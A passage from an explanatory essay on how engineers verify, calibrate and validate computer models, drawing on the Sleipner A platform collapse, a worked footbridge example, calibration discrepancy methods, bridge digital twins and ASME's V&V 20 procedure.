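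Richardson extrapolation, named after the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, then estimates what an infinitely fine mesh would give:

f₁ + (f₁ − f₂)/(rᵖ − 1) = 51.6 + 1.5/3 = 52.1 mm.

Patrick Roache, an American specialist in computational fluid dynamics, proposed a standard way to report the remaining uncertainty, the **grid convergence index**:

GCI = 1.25 × [(f₁ − f₂)/f₁]/(rᵖ − 1) = 1.25 × (1.5/51.6)/3 = 0.012, or about 1.2%.

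The 1.25 is a safety factor for studies with at least three meshes. Roache recommended a factor of 3 for studies with only two, where the engineer has to assume the order of convergence. She can now report 51.6 mm with a numerical uncertainty of about 0.6 mm, which is the "known error" that premise 1 requires. The exact solution, 52.1 mm, is within that range.

The formula has three unknowns, so it will fit nearly any three results that steadily approach a value, and the fit alone is weak evidence. She can also check whether the observed order agrees with theory. If the theoretical order is 2 and she finds 0.7, either the meshes are too coarse for the formula to apply or something is wrong with the program. A fourth run would be a better test, because she could compare its result with the 52.0 mm that the formula predicts.

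A mesh study also tests only the quantity the analyst tracks. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a technical exercise from an association of simulation engineers, includes a mesh study of a wall under uniform pressure. When the analyst calculated the bending moment by adding up the stresses, one version of the result got worse between the second mesh and the third before it started to improve. Getting within 5% took 32 elements along each edge, more than many practising engineers would think reasonable. Other quantities never converge. At a sharp inward corner, the equations of elasticity give an infinite stress, so the calculated stress keeps rising as the mesh gets finer and has no finite limit to extrapolate to.

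### The loss of Sleipner A

The wall in the NAFEMS exercise comes from Sleipner A, a North Sea gas platform that Norwegian Contractors was building near Stavanger for Statoil, the state oil company. The platform's concrete base was 110 metres high and consisted of 24 hollow cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts to carry the deck. Norwegian Contractors had already built eleven bases of this type, some much larger.

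Where the cells met, their walls enclosed small triangular spaces called tricells. These were open at the top, so once the cells were under water, the sea filled them and pushed outwards on their walls. The pressure would be greatest just before the deck went on, when the crew had to sink the base about 20 metres deeper than it would stand in service. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000) explain in *Failure of an Offshore Platform* that the designers couldn't simply make the walls thicker, because a base that is too heavy won't float. Designers of these structures therefore work with rather low safety factors.

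On 23 August 1991, the crew was lowering the base in a ballast test when a loud bang came from inside it, followed by two smaller ones. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), almost 1,000 tonnes of water a minute poured into one of the shafts, far more than the pumps could handle. The base sank in about 18 minutes, long enough for all 22 people on board to escape uninjured. It imploded on the way down and left only rubble, so the investigators had to work mainly from the design documents.

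They traced the leak to a tricell wall. The designers had modelled the base with 23,000 finite elements, and where the wall failed the model gave shear forces that were only 53% of the correct values, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil cites design errors in Sleipner structure loss* (1991) reported. In other words, the calculation was 47% too low. (Some later accounts put the shortfall at 43% or 45%.)

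In *Resonating Cultures*, Wackers (2004) used internal company reports and interviews with the engineers to reconstruct how the mesh came about. The team had made the walls thinner to save weight, and then found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness. It fixed this by filling in the sharp corners of each tricell with concrete, which shortened the walls between their supports. In the computer model, this change reduced the elements in each wall from six to four. Some elements were also skewed, by 13 and 26 degrees. The team knew about the skewed elements and had them looked at, but according to a handbook for its program, NASTRAN, results would generally be good up to 45 degrees.

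NAFEMS tested how such a mesh affects the shear stresses, which the program calculates at sample points inside the elements. Averaged across the wall, the shear at those points was exactly right with rectangular elements but wrong by about 48% with distorted elements like those in the Sleipner model. The NAFEMS model is flat and much simpler than the original, so the near match with 47% may be partly luck, but it shows that distortion alone can cause an error of that size. The sample points also lie some way from the end of the wall, where the shear is greatest, so the designers had to extrapolate. According to an undergraduate paper, *The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform* (Barry, 2013), they fitted a parabola to the results, although shear under an even pressure varies linearly.

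An engineer could have found the error with a pencil. The wall is like the footbridge turned on its side, with an even load along it and a support at each end. By symmetry each end carries half the load, so the shear there is

V = pℓ/2,

where p is the water pressure and ℓ the length of the wall. In the NAFEMS model ℓ is 5 metres. Under 65 metres of water the pressure is about 650 kPa, so each end has to carry roughly 1,600 kN for every metre of the wall's height. A calculation that found only 53% of this would have reported about 860 kN and left nearly half the force of the water with nothing to hold it up. The formula contains no stiffness and needs no mesh, for the same reason that the moment on the footbridge didn't depend on EI. NAFEMS adds that the forces at the nodes balance the load however coarse the mesh is. An engineer who reads the shear from those forces, instead of from the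 stresses, gets the right answer even from a poor mesh.

The bad mesh was only one cause of the platform's sinking. Because the calculated shear was low, the designers stopped the stirrups (steel loops that strengthen a wall against shear) just below the place where the wall later failed. Across each corner of the tricell they put a straight bar with a plate at each end, but the bar was only about a metre long, too short to reach far into the walls. Statoil's investigators thought that the joint would have been badly designed even with the correct forces, because it needed a detailed analysis of its own. The design code's formula also greatly overestimated the wall's shear strength, predicting that the wall would hold until the water pressure reached that under 120 metres of water. Verification cannot detect this kind of error, because it is in the equations themselves.

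The firm responsible for the structural design hired Collins and Vecchio to study the failure with a program they had developed for reinforced concrete. Its first run predicted that the wall would fail at 62 metres of head, with a crack running round the ends of the bars. The wall actually failed at an estimated 65 metres. The researchers knew that figure beforehand, but Norwegian Contractors also had eight sections of the structure tested at full scale, which confirmed the cause. Collins and colleagues calculated that either continuing the stirrups upwards or making the bars half a metre longer would have added about 20 metres to the head the wall could bear. The wall would then have survived the planned maximum of 70 metres, but still fallen well short of the 105 metres that a safety factor of 1.5 required.

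Wackers objects to calling any of this an error. He argues that the "fundamental errors" in the official accounts look like errors only in hindsight, because no rule prohibited skewed elements, the previous platforms had stood, and the design had passed every review. He is right that nobody broke a rule, but anyone could have found the missing half of the load in 1988 by comparing the shear at the ends of the wall with the pressure on it. The earlier platforms were also poor evidence that the mesh was sound, because the team had just changed it.

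None of these accounts attributes the failure to a bug in NASTRAN. Code verification would have found nothing wrong; the designers lacked solution verification. The Norwegian Petroleum Museum reports that the designers had made the same error on another platform, Draugen, and that work on its base stopped for about three months while Shell had the design checked. For the new Sleipner base, the engineers went back to the slide-rule methods of the 1970s. By the time new computer results arrived, they had designed the whole structure by hand and the builders had finished most of it.

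### How far verification can be trusted

In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) argue that engineers can verify both programs and individual solutions with high confidence, although the methods still need work, and that validation is the greater obstacle. Engineers can check a numerical solution by refining the mesh, manufacturing another test problem or comparing two programs, which takes little more than computer time. To check the equations themselves, they need measurements of the real system, which may be expensive or may not exist yet. Sleipner A fits this view even though its analysis contained a numerical error. A one-line formula would have exposed that error, while finding out how strong the joint really was took laboratory tests on full-size concrete.

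The philosopher Eric Winsberg doubts that checking the solution can be neatly separated from checking the equations. In practice, he argues, modellers often adjust the equations to suit the solver and judge both together by whether the results look right, rather than first choosing the equations on physical grounds and then finding a way to solve them, as textbooks describe. One of his examples is artificial viscosity. A shock wave in air is far thinner than any practical mesh element, and many programs become unstable when simulating one. Programmers therefore add a term that makes the air behave as if it were much more viscous near the shock, which spreads the shock over several elements. They choose the amount of viscosity to suit the mesh. Real air doesn't have this extra viscosity, so checking that the program solves the modified equations correctly doesn't show that it solves the equations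 for air.

Winsberg's point applies most strongly to fluids and climate, where modellers must approximate much of what happens between the points of the mesh. It applies much less to the footbridge, whose equation was settled long before computers. Even there, an engineer can accidentally mix up errors in the solution with errors in the model. Suppose the real bridge sags by exactly 52.1 mm, and she adjusts the stiffness in her coarsest model, which gave 44.1 mm, until it agrees. The stiffness will then be 15% too low, which cancels the error from the mesh. If a colleague later runs the same model on the finest mesh to improve its accuracy, it will predict a sag of 61 mm.

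## Fitting the model to measurements

The second premise requires the parameters to be right, but some are hard to measure directly. Engineers can't put a finished bridge in a testing machine, for example, so they calibrate the model against the bridge's response to a known load.

Suppose the footbridge is built and then load-tested. A crew places water tanks along the deck until they have added 10 kN/m, and a surveyor measures how far midspan has dropped. The model predicts 52.1 mm, but the bridge sags only 40 mm. The test shows that the bridge can carry this load today. However, the 12 mm gap means that something in the model is wrong, and engineers use the same model to calculate the stresses.

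### Two models that fit the same test

One engineer decides that the steel must be stiffer than he assumed. The sag is inversely proportional to the stiffness, so he multiplies E by 52.1/40, or 1.30, which raises it from 200 to 260 GPa. The model now gives exactly 40 mm, but no structural steel is that stiff. Grades of steel vary a lot in strength but hardly at all in stiffness.

His colleague leaves the steel alone and suspects the bearings. Rust could make them resist turning, so she adds a rotational spring of stiffness k at each end of the beam. A bearing that turns through an angle θ now pushes back with a moment M = kθ, and the two moments together lift midspan by ML²/(8EI). To lift it by 12.1 mm, M has to be 96.7 kN m. The ends of the beam then turn through

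θ = wL³/(24EI) − ML/(2EI) = 0.00592 radians,

so k = M/θ = 16.3 MN m/rad. Her model also gives exactly 40 mm.

The two models give different bending moments at midspan. With stiff steel the moment is still 500 kN m, because its formula doesn't contain E. With stiff bearings it is 500 − 96.7, or about 403 kN m. The moment determines the stress in the steel, and the engineers can't tell from the load test which value is right. Repeating the test at half the load wouldn't help, since both models would predict 20 mm.

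Other measurements might help. The engineers could measure the sag a quarter of the way along, the angle at the ends, or the natural frequencies, which are the rates at which the bridge vibrates when something disturbs it. At the lowest frequency the whole span moves up and down together, and at the next one half rises while the other falls. The models predict:

| | Original model | Stiff steel | Stiff bearings |
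|---|---|---|---|
| Sag at midspan | 52.1 mm | 40.0 mm | 40.0 mm |
| Sag at a quarter of the span | 37.1 mm | 28.5 mm | 28.0 mm |
| Rotation at each end | 0.0083 rad | 0.0064 rad | 0.0059 rad |
| Lowest natural frequency | – | 14% higher | 14% higher |
| Second natural frequency | – | 14% higher | 4% higher |
| Moment at midspan | 500 kN m | 500 kN m | 403 kN m |

A second sag measurement would barely help distinguish the models, because their predictions differ by only half a millimetre. Measuring the lowest frequency is no better. The second frequency distinguishes them easily, because stiffer steel raises every frequency by the same proportion, while springs at the ends affect the higher frequencies less.

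Suppose the colleague is right about the rust, and the bearings break free a year later. Under the same load, the bridge sags 52.1 mm again and the moment returns to 500 kN m, but both fitted models still predict a sag of 40 mm. The engineer with the impossible steel happens to have the right moment. His colleague's model now underestimates it by almost a fifth, even though she found the real cause. She could get the right answer by setting the stiffness of her springs to zero, but the fit gives her no reason to do so.

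A more sensible explanation for the 260 GPa is that the girder's cross-section may be stiffer than the drawings suggest, since handrails and deck plates can add stiffness. The model contains only the product EI, so a raised E could be compensating for an I that is too low. In that case 260 GPa is a useful number, but it isn't the stiffness of steel. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, distinguish physical parameters, which have a meaning outside the model, from tuning parameters, whose "true" value is whatever makes the model fit best. A physical parameter can become a tuning parameter without anyone noticing, because it keeps its name and units.

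### An equation with room for a wrong model

Both engineers assumed that the model would be right once they had found the right parameter values. In 2001 two British statisticians, Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a framework that drops this assumption. It rests on the equation

measurement = model output at the best parameters + discrepancy + noise,

or, in symbols,

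zᵢ = η(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ.

Here xᵢ stands for the conditions of the i-th measurement, such as the load, and θ now stands for the parameters, not an angle. The noise ε differs at random from one reading to the next, so it tends to average out, but the discrepancy δ doesn't, because it is the same every time the crew applies the same load. *Learning model discrepancy* (Gardner, Rogers, Lord and colleagues, 2021) lists simplified or missing physics and numerical approximations among the causes of discrepancy. An engineer can keep the numerical part small by refining her mesh, and treat the rest as an error in the equations.

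The data give only the sum of the model's prediction and the discrepancy. For the footbridge, the discrepancy is −12.1 mm if E is 200 GPa, −7.3 mm if E is 220 GPa, and zero if E is 260 GPa. In each case, the prediction and the discrepancy add up to 40 mm. Wong, Storlie and Lee (2015) give the general argument in *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration*. For any two values of the parameters, the discrepancy can be defined as whatever remains when the model's output is subtracted from reality. Both combinations of parameters and discrepancy then predict exactly the same measurements, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. According to Dai and Chien (2018), in *Another Look at Statistical Calibration*, K. Beven and P. Diggle first noticed the problem when they commented on Kennedy and O'Hagan's paper.

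Kennedy and O'Hagan's method still gives an answer because it is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a probability distribution for the parameters and another for the discrepancy, and updates both with the data. For the discrepancy, they used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves that usually favours smooth ones. The result depends partly on these starting distributions, however much data the analyst collects.

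Wong and colleagues get around this problem by redefining the best parameters as the ones that bring the model closest to reality on average, and letting the discrepancy account for the remainder. This definition normally gives a single answer, which for the footbridge's stiffness is 260 GPa. Li and Xiong think the definition is perfect for tuning parameters but can be badly wrong for physical ones. They propose splitting the discrepancy into one part caused by the wrong equations and another caused by the wrong parameter values. The data can then identify the parameters if the analyst specifies the average of the first part in advance. If she has no information about it, they suggest zero, which they consider reasonable for many applications. For the footbridge, assuming zero gives 260 GPa again, and she would get 200 GPa only if she already knew that the wrong equations account for −12.1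 mm.

*A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) recommends using a discrepancy function without restricting its shape beforehand, and says that modelling it should ideally not interfere with the rest of the calibration. These aims conflict, because an unrestricted discrepancy can absorb any change in the parameters.

### The simple machine

It may seem easier to leave the discrepancy out, and most people who fit models do. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows what this can do with an example that he and Jenný Brynjarsdóttir had studied the year before. A machine turns effort x into work y. The model is a straight line, y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency without losses. Its true value is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction and follows the curve

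y = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x).

At low effort the curve is almost straight, and it takes a lot of noisy data to see that it bends at all. O'Hagan fitted the straight line to simulated measurements over three ranges of effort. The estimates of β, with their standard deviations in brackets, were:

| Number of measurements | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
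| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With 91 measurements between 2 and 6, the true value is 17 standard deviations from the estimate. The entry 0.656 is almost exactly right, but only by luck, and more data over the same range moved the estimate away from the true value. The standard deviation shrinks because it measures how precisely the data determine the best straight line, and it doesn't account for the possibility that the machine doesn't follow a straight line.

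The estimate also depends on where the measurements were taken, which is a warning sign. If β were a fixed property of the machine and the model were right, all three columns would converge to the same number.

Using the correct parameter value wouldn't make the model's predictions accurate, either. At an effort of 6, the real machine does 3.0 units of work. The line fitted to efforts below 2 predicts 3.6, while a line with the true efficiency of 0.65 does worse, predicting 3.9. O'Hagan's other example, an object that warms up in a hot medium and then cools with it, shows the same conflict between accurate estimates and accurate predictions. When fitted to measurements over the widest range of times, the model predicted a peak temperature of 11.85, close to the real 12.17, but estimated the initial heating rate at 12.77 when the true value was 10. When fitted over the shortest range, it estimated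 the heating rate at 10.57, which was nearly right, but predicted a peak of 19.42.

Adding a Gaussian process for the discrepancy made the simple machine's results less overconfident. The range of plausible values for β became much wider and stopped getting worse with more data, although it still missed 0.65. Predictions within the range of the measurements were good and improved with more data. More data didn't improve predictions beyond that range, because it contained no information about the discrepancy there.

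Knowing something about the discrepancy beforehand does help. An engineer who understands friction knows that the machine loses nothing at zero effort and that the loss grows as the effort increases. O'Hagan built this in by requiring the discrepancy to be zero and flat at zero effort, and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. Such facts, which come from physics rather than the measurements, rule out many of the curves that would otherwise compensate for a wrong β. Predicting far outside the data takes even more of them. Similarly, the footbridge engineers can reject 260 GPa because of the many tests people have done on steel, independently of the load test.

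### A heart cell that passed its test

The simple machine has one parameter. In *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model*, Lei, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) examined whether a detailed model that fits well and passes a test is safer, using models of a human heart cell. With each beat, the voltage across the cell's membrane rises sharply and then returns to its resting level, as currents of charged particles flow in and out through channels. The researchers fitted eight parameters, which set the maximum sizes of different currents.

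The researchers needed to know the truth to judge the fit, so they used one published model in place of a real cell. They simulated its voltage and added a little noise. Then they fitted a second published model, a modified version of the first, to this data as if they didn't know where it had come from. The two models contain the same currents, and only five of these behave differently over time. Someone who fits a model to a real cell can't assume that the model resembles the cell this closely.

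They fitted the second model to five beats at one beat per second, and the fit was excellent. Next they tested it at two beats per second on data they had not used in the fitting, which is a common way to validate heart-cell models. Its predictions were very accurate. Finally they used it to predict the effect of a drug that blocks 75% of a potassium current called IKr. Drug developers care about this current because blocking it can disturb the heart's rhythm. Each beat lasted somewhat longer in the simulated "real" cell, but in the fitted model the voltage did not return to its resting level at all.

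The model gave no sign that this prediction was doubtful. The researchers drew 200 sets of parameter values from the plausible range found by the calibration, and the resulting predictions were indistinguishable by eye. As a check, they fitted the first model to its own data, and this recovered the right parameters and predicted the drug's effect correctly. So the data contained enough information, and the error came from the second model's equations.

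The fitted values suggest what went wrong. None of the eight was close to its value in the simulated cell, and two were at the lowest level the researchers allowed, a tenth of the original. Those two belong to currents that help bring the voltage back down, so the fitted cell probably relied too heavily on IKr to lower it. This made no visible difference until the drug removed most of IKr. The colleague's footbridge model relies on its bearings in the same way.

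Lei and colleagues explain the false confidence with a standard result in statistics. When a model cannot describe the true process exactly, the estimates usually still converge as data accumulate, but to "pseudo-true" values, the ones that make the model fit the data best. The stated uncertainty about these values shrinks towards zero. It can correctly describe how precisely the pseudo-true values are known and still give no information about how far they are from the physical ones.

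The researchers then added a discrepancy term, this time to two models of a single channel, with mixed results. In one model, a term that depended on time cut the typical error on the calibration data from 39 to 26 picoamps, but raised it from 68 to 109 under a different pattern of voltages, because it had fitted the timing of the original experiment. A term that depended on the voltage and the channel's state gave a smaller error of 77 under the new pattern, but the model with no discrepancy term still made the best average prediction. In the other model, the term based on voltage and state improved the predictions. Lei and colleagues accept that prior knowledge of the kind used for the simple machine would help, but point out that in many realistic problems nobody has it.

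### Calibrating real bridges

Structural engineers call this work model updating. In a load test, they park trucks of known weight on a bridge and measure how far it moves. In a vibration test, they record how it shakes and extract its natural frequencies and mode shapes, the patterns of movement at each frequency. A load test measures stiffness fairly directly but usually requires closing the bridge. Traffic or wind can provide the vibration for free, but the frequencies depend on mass as well as stiffness, so an error in the assumed mass causes an error in the estimated stiffness.

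As on the footbridge, a single frequency may not distinguish between two explanations. *A Vehicle-Integrated Approach to Digital Twin Deployment for Bridges* (2026) describes updating a simplified model of the Old Ada Bridge, first using its three lowest bending modes in the undamaged state and then adding measurements from damaged states. With the added measurements, the model carried over better to conditions other than the intact one. Damage changes how the structure carries its load, so a parameter that had been compensating for an error elsewhere in the model is less likely to fit both states. Few owners will allow a bridge they intend to keep to be damaged for this purpose.

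A digital twin is a model that engineers keep updating with data from sensors on the real structure. The updates help when a parameter drifts, for example because steel corrodes. *Bayesian Data Integration and Model Updating in Probabilistic Digital Twins* (2026) describes a twin that uses displacement measurements to revise both the stiffness and the rate of deterioration. To imitate the flaws of real models, its developers made the twin assume a fixed measurement error of 2 cm, while the actual error in their simulated data was 1% of the displacement. This flaw is fairly mild, because misjudging the noise mostly makes an estimate too confident or too cautious, whereas a wrong assumption about the supports can shift the estimate permanently in one direction.

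The Nibelungenbrücke, a road bridge in Worms, Germany, provided a harder test. In *Embedding model-form uncertainty in probabilistic calibration of digital twins for bridges*, Andrés Arcones, Weiser and colleagues (2026) calibrated a model of the bridge's temperature against two years of measurements. Temperature matters because sunshine on the deck warms the top of a bridge more than the bottom and bends it, and engineers can mistake this movement for a change in the structure. The model covers only a two-dimensional slice through the bridge and leaves out the asphalt, among other things. The researchers knew it was wrong and wanted its predictions to reflect the resulting uncertainty.

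Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation makes this difficult because it corrects the output. On the footbridge, the correction would be −12.1 mm of sag. An engineer who needs the bending moment can't do anything with that number, since a correction in millimetres doesn't pass through the equations and come out in kN m. Andrés Arcones and colleagues therefore put the discrepancy inside the parameters:

measurement = model output at (parameters + discrepancy) + noise.

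For example, the model has a spread of values for how quickly the deck loses heat to the air, rather than a single value, and the spread is wide enough to account for the model's errors. Each value gives a complete set of temperatures. From these, the researchers could calculate how much the uneven heating curves the cross-section, which no sensor measures, and how uncertain that result is. They checked the predicted temperatures separately in different seasons. They acknowledge that the method is limited to the conditions the measurements covered and isn't guaranteed to capture every source of error.

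The range of predictions depends on which parameter the engineers vary. If the footbridge engineers let the steel's stiffness range from 200 to 260 GPa, the model predicts sags from 52 down to 40 mm but always a moment of 500 kN m. If they let the stiffness of the springs at the bearings range from zero to 16.3 MN m/rad, it predicts the same sags, but moments from 500 down to 403 kN m. Morrison (2019), in *Embedded discrepancy operators in reduced models of interacting species*, makes the related objection that random parameters can't represent physics that the equations leave out. Morrison proposes adding a new term to the equations, restricted by the physical laws known to hold, and calibrating it over many different scenarios. This also requires the modeller to know roughly where the missing physics belongs.

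### Keeping every model that survives

All these methods start from one model, but Ian Smith and Romain Pasquier, engineers at the Swiss university EPFL, start from many and use the measurements to rule some out. According to EPFL's *Forever young*, Smith does this because the assumptions in a bridge model, such as whether to include the sidewalk or how stiff to make the joints and bearings, push its errors consistently in one direction. Random errors tend to cancel, but these systematic errors cancel only if those in one direction happen to equal those in the other. A best fit can therefore easily hide them by giving a parameter the wrong value.

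Smith and Pasquier tried their method on an eight-lane road bridge in New Jersey. They installed displacement sensors, parked up to a dozen trucks on the bridge in various arrangements, and compared the measured movements with the predictions of many models. They discarded the models whose predictions differed too much from the measurements. When every version of one type of model failed, they took this as a sign that its assumptions were wrong and proposed another type. After four rounds they had a set of models that reliably reproduced the bridge's behaviour.

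The method needs a rule for how much disagreement is too much. mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, part of the documentation for a statistical software package, describes a measure called implausibility. For a single measurement it is

(measurement − model output)² ÷ (variance of the noise + variance of the discrepancy).

Suppose the footbridge engineers estimate a standard deviation of 0.6 mm for the measurement error and 0.8 mm for the discrepancy. The variances add up to 1 mm², so if the engineers reject anything with an implausibility above 9, they keep every model that predicts a sag between 37 and 43 mm. They let the bearings range from free to stiff, and the bending stiffness from 5% below its design value, in case the steel is thinner than the drawings show, to 30% above it, in case the handrails add stiffness. The remaining models predict midspan moments from about 365 to 500 kN m. If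 the engineers also measured the second natural frequency and found it only 4% above the original prediction, they could discard the models that combine free bearings with a much stiffer beam.

The engineers set the 0.8 mm by judgement, and the method is only as good as that judgement. If they set it too low, they may reject a model that is nearly right, and if they set it too high, they will reject hardly any models. But they no longer have to choose between two explanations that the data can't separate, and they can see that the load test leaves the moment uncertain by more than 100 kN m.

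This matters for old bridges because owners would like to use any strength the original designers didn't count on. Smith estimates that existing infrastructure has at least a trillion dollars' worth of such reserve capacity. In the stiff-bearing model, the footbridge appears to have a reserve of 97 kN m, which would disappear if the bearings slipped.

Lei and colleagues tried a similar approach on the heart cell. They kept every set of parameters that came reasonably close to the data at one beat per second, rather than only the best fit, and found 1,079 of them. The sets gave widely varying predictions for the drug, and the range included the right answer. Only 70 sets predicted the effect well, and the researchers had no way to pick them out without an experiment much closer to the one they wanted to predict.

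## Testing the model against independent measurements

Two fitted models of the footbridge now match the load test exactly. In one, the sag is small because the steel is 30% stiffer than normal; in the other, it is small because the bearings resist turning. To validate either model, the engineers need a measurement they did not use in the fitting. Engineers have an established procedure for trying to validate a model, though some philosophers doubt that anyone can.

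The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes standards for testing models against measurements. The *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2019), or V&V 10, provides a common vocabulary and general guidance for models of structures. ASME reaffirmed it in 2025, and it is still the current edition. The arithmetic is in the *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), or V&V 20, which ASME reaffirmed in 2021. Despite the standard's title, its method works just as well for a bridge. ASME's catalogue (2026) lists newer companions to both standards, including a 2024 supplement to V&V 20 for comparing a model with many measurements at once.

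### Planning the test

The engineer first has to decide what she will use the model for and how much error she can accept. *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012), a chapter of the National Research Council's report on computer models, calls this acceptable error the tolerance and bases it on the intended use. The chapter returns to the falling balls to predict how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres. If an error of up to two seconds is acceptable, rough initial guesses about gravity and air resistance might be good enough. A tighter tolerance requires measurements. ASME's standard for medical devices applies similar reasoning to the evidence as a whole. The model has to be more credible when a decision relies on it more heavily or when the consequences of getting it wrong are worse.

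Suppose the footbridge engineer needs the midspan moment to within 24 kN m, about 6% of the 403 kN m that the stiff-bearing model predicts. No sensor measures a bending moment directly. She chooses to measure the angle through which the ends of the beam turn instead, because stiff bearings reduce both that angle and the moment. One milliradian (mrad) is a slope of one millimetre per metre. In her model, an error of 0.1 mrad in the angle corresponds to an error of 4 kN m in the moment, so her tolerance for the angle is 0.6 mrad.

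Whoever runs a test should define the quantity to be predicted precisely beforehand. TU Delft ran a contest to predict the strength of two concrete beams, and one of them had two peak loads. The load dropped sharply when the joint between two parts of the beam cracked, then rose again until the concrete crushed. Either peak could count as the beam's strength, so the organisers had to score the entries in two ways. The top three happened to earn the same points under both.

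The rival models should also predict different values for the measurement. A second sag measurement would barely separate the two footbridge models, but their predicted end rotations differ by 0.5 mrad, or about 8%. The test conditions also matter. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a set of teaching slides, gives the example of a city traffic model, which planners should test with rush-hour data, not data from a quiet Sunday morning. ASME prefers experiments designed to test the model to historical records, and notes that engineers often test the components of a complex system separately as well as the whole. On the footbridge, they could take out one bearing and measure in a laboratory how hard it is to turn.

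Finally, the engineer should write down her prediction before anyone reads the sensors. Even an honest engineer who already knows the readings may find good reasons to refine the mesh or revise the load until the model agrees with them, and then stop looking for reasons to change it.

### Comparing the prediction with the measurement

V&V 20 starts from the comparison error, which is the simulated value minus the measured one:

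E = S − D.

Only part of E comes from the model's equations. The program may have solved them inexactly, someone may have given it slightly wrong inputs, and the sensor may have misread. So

E = δ_model + δ_num + δ_input − δ_D,

where the four terms are the errors in the model, the numerical solution, the inputs and the data. Nobody knows the last three, but engineers can estimate how large each is likely to be, as a standard deviation u. If the three errors are independent, their uncertainties combine as the root of the sum of squares, which V&V 20 calls the **validation uncertainty**:

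u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²).

If the errors also follow a normal distribution, the model's own error lies within E ± 2u_val with a probability of about 95%.

For the second footbridge test, the crew loads the deck with 10 kN/m again and fixes tilt sensors to the ends of the girder. They read 5.9 mrad. The engineer puts the numerical uncertainty at 0.05 mrad from a mesh study, the input uncertainty at 0.15 (mostly from the weight of the water and the fitted parameters) and the measurement uncertainty at 0.10. Then

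u_val = √(0.05² + 0.15² + 0.10²) = 0.19 mrad.

| | Stiff steel | Stiff bearings |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rotation, S | 6.4 mrad | 5.9 mrad |
| Measured rotation, D | 5.9 mrad | 5.9 mrad |
| Comparison error, E | 0.5 mrad | 0.0 mrad |
| Likely range of the model's error | 0.12 to 0.88 mrad | −0.38 to 0.38 mrad |

The stiff-steel model's range doesn't include zero, so uncertainty in the solution, inputs and sensors probably can't explain the whole difference. The top of the range is also well above the tolerance, so the model may not be accurate enough. For the stiff-bearing model, the whole range fits inside ±0.6 mrad. A perfect sensor would reduce the validation uncertainty only from 0.19 to 0.16 mrad, because most of it comes from the inputs, so money for a better test would be better spent on weighing the water more carefully.

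V&V 20 has a worked example with a similar structure, in which the doubtful part is a joint, as it was on the footbridge. It compares a model's prediction of the heat flow in a tube with metal fins to the measured value, then repeats the comparison with a model that includes the contact between fin and tube.

Engineers don't always include all three uncertainties. *Comparison of the V&V10.1 and V&V20 Modeling Error Quantification Procedures* applies two ASME methods to a beam clamped at one end, where the stiffness of the material and the flexibility of the clamp are uncertain. Under the procedure in V&V 10.1, an illustrated companion to V&V 10, engineers either assume or demonstrate that the numerical, input and measurement uncertainties are negligible, then leave them out. For the footbridge, this would give an error of exactly 0.5 mrad instead of a range from 0.12 to 0.88 mrad.

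The input uncertainty also combines two kinds of doubt. The engineer's doubt about the weight of the water matters only for this test, but her doubt about the bearings will affect every later prediction she makes with the model. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories, an American research centre, call uncertainties that come with the model "traveling". If she combines the two kinds in one number, the model's vagueness makes the comparison easier to pass, and the user may forget that the model is still vague.

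### Why a poor measurement can help a poor model

Suppose the crew had used cheap tilt sensors with an uncertainty of 0.5 mrad. The validation uncertainty would be 0.52 mrad, and the likely error would range from −0.54 to 1.54 mrad for the stiff-steel model and from −1.04 to 1.04 mrad for the stiff-bearing model. Both ranges include zero. An engineer who accepts any model whose disagreement with the data is within the uncertainty would accept both, but the stiff-steel model would pass only because the sensors were imprecise.

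The tolerance keeps rough measurements from making the test easier to pass. If the engineer requires the whole range to fit inside ±0.6 mrad, neither model passes with the cheap sensors, and she knows she needs better ones. The drawback is that even a perfect model can fail if the measurements are too rough.

Brake (2014) notes in *A method for the quantification of model form error* that people often declare a model valid when its predictions are close enough to the data, without considering how accurate it would be under slightly different conditions, such as a higher load.

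The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a **severe test**, one that it would probably have failed if it were false. Parker (2008), in *Computer simulation through an error-statistical lens*, applied this idea to simulations and argued that it could significantly improve how scientists evaluate them.

We can roughly calculate the severity of the footbridge test. With the good sensors, the stiff-bearing model passes if the whole range fits inside the tolerance, which requires E to be less than about 0.22 mrad in either direction. Suppose the steel is stiffer and the ends actually turn by 6.4 mrad. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the stiff-bearing model would then have had more than a 90% chance of failing, so its pass is good evidence against the stiff-steel explanation. With the cheap sensors and the looser rule, it would have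 had only about a 15% chance of failing, so a pass would be very weak evidence.

A test that is likely to expose one error in a model can easily miss another. Suppose the handrails make the beam 15% stiffer and the bearings are about half as stiff as the engineer thinks. The beam would still sag 40 mm in the first test, and its ends would turn by 6.2 mrad. The stiff-bearing model would then still have had more than a one-in-three chance of passing. But the midspan moment would be 451 kN m, exceeding the engineer's prediction by 48 kN m, twice the error she can accept. Her conversion from moment to angle assumed a value for the beam's stiffness that would be wrong in this case. To rule out the combination, she could measure the second natural frequency, which should be 9% above the original model's value if the combination is right and 4% above it if the bearings alone are responsible.

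The heart-cell model also passed a weak test, because a model that relied on the wrong current could predict the faster beats just as well.

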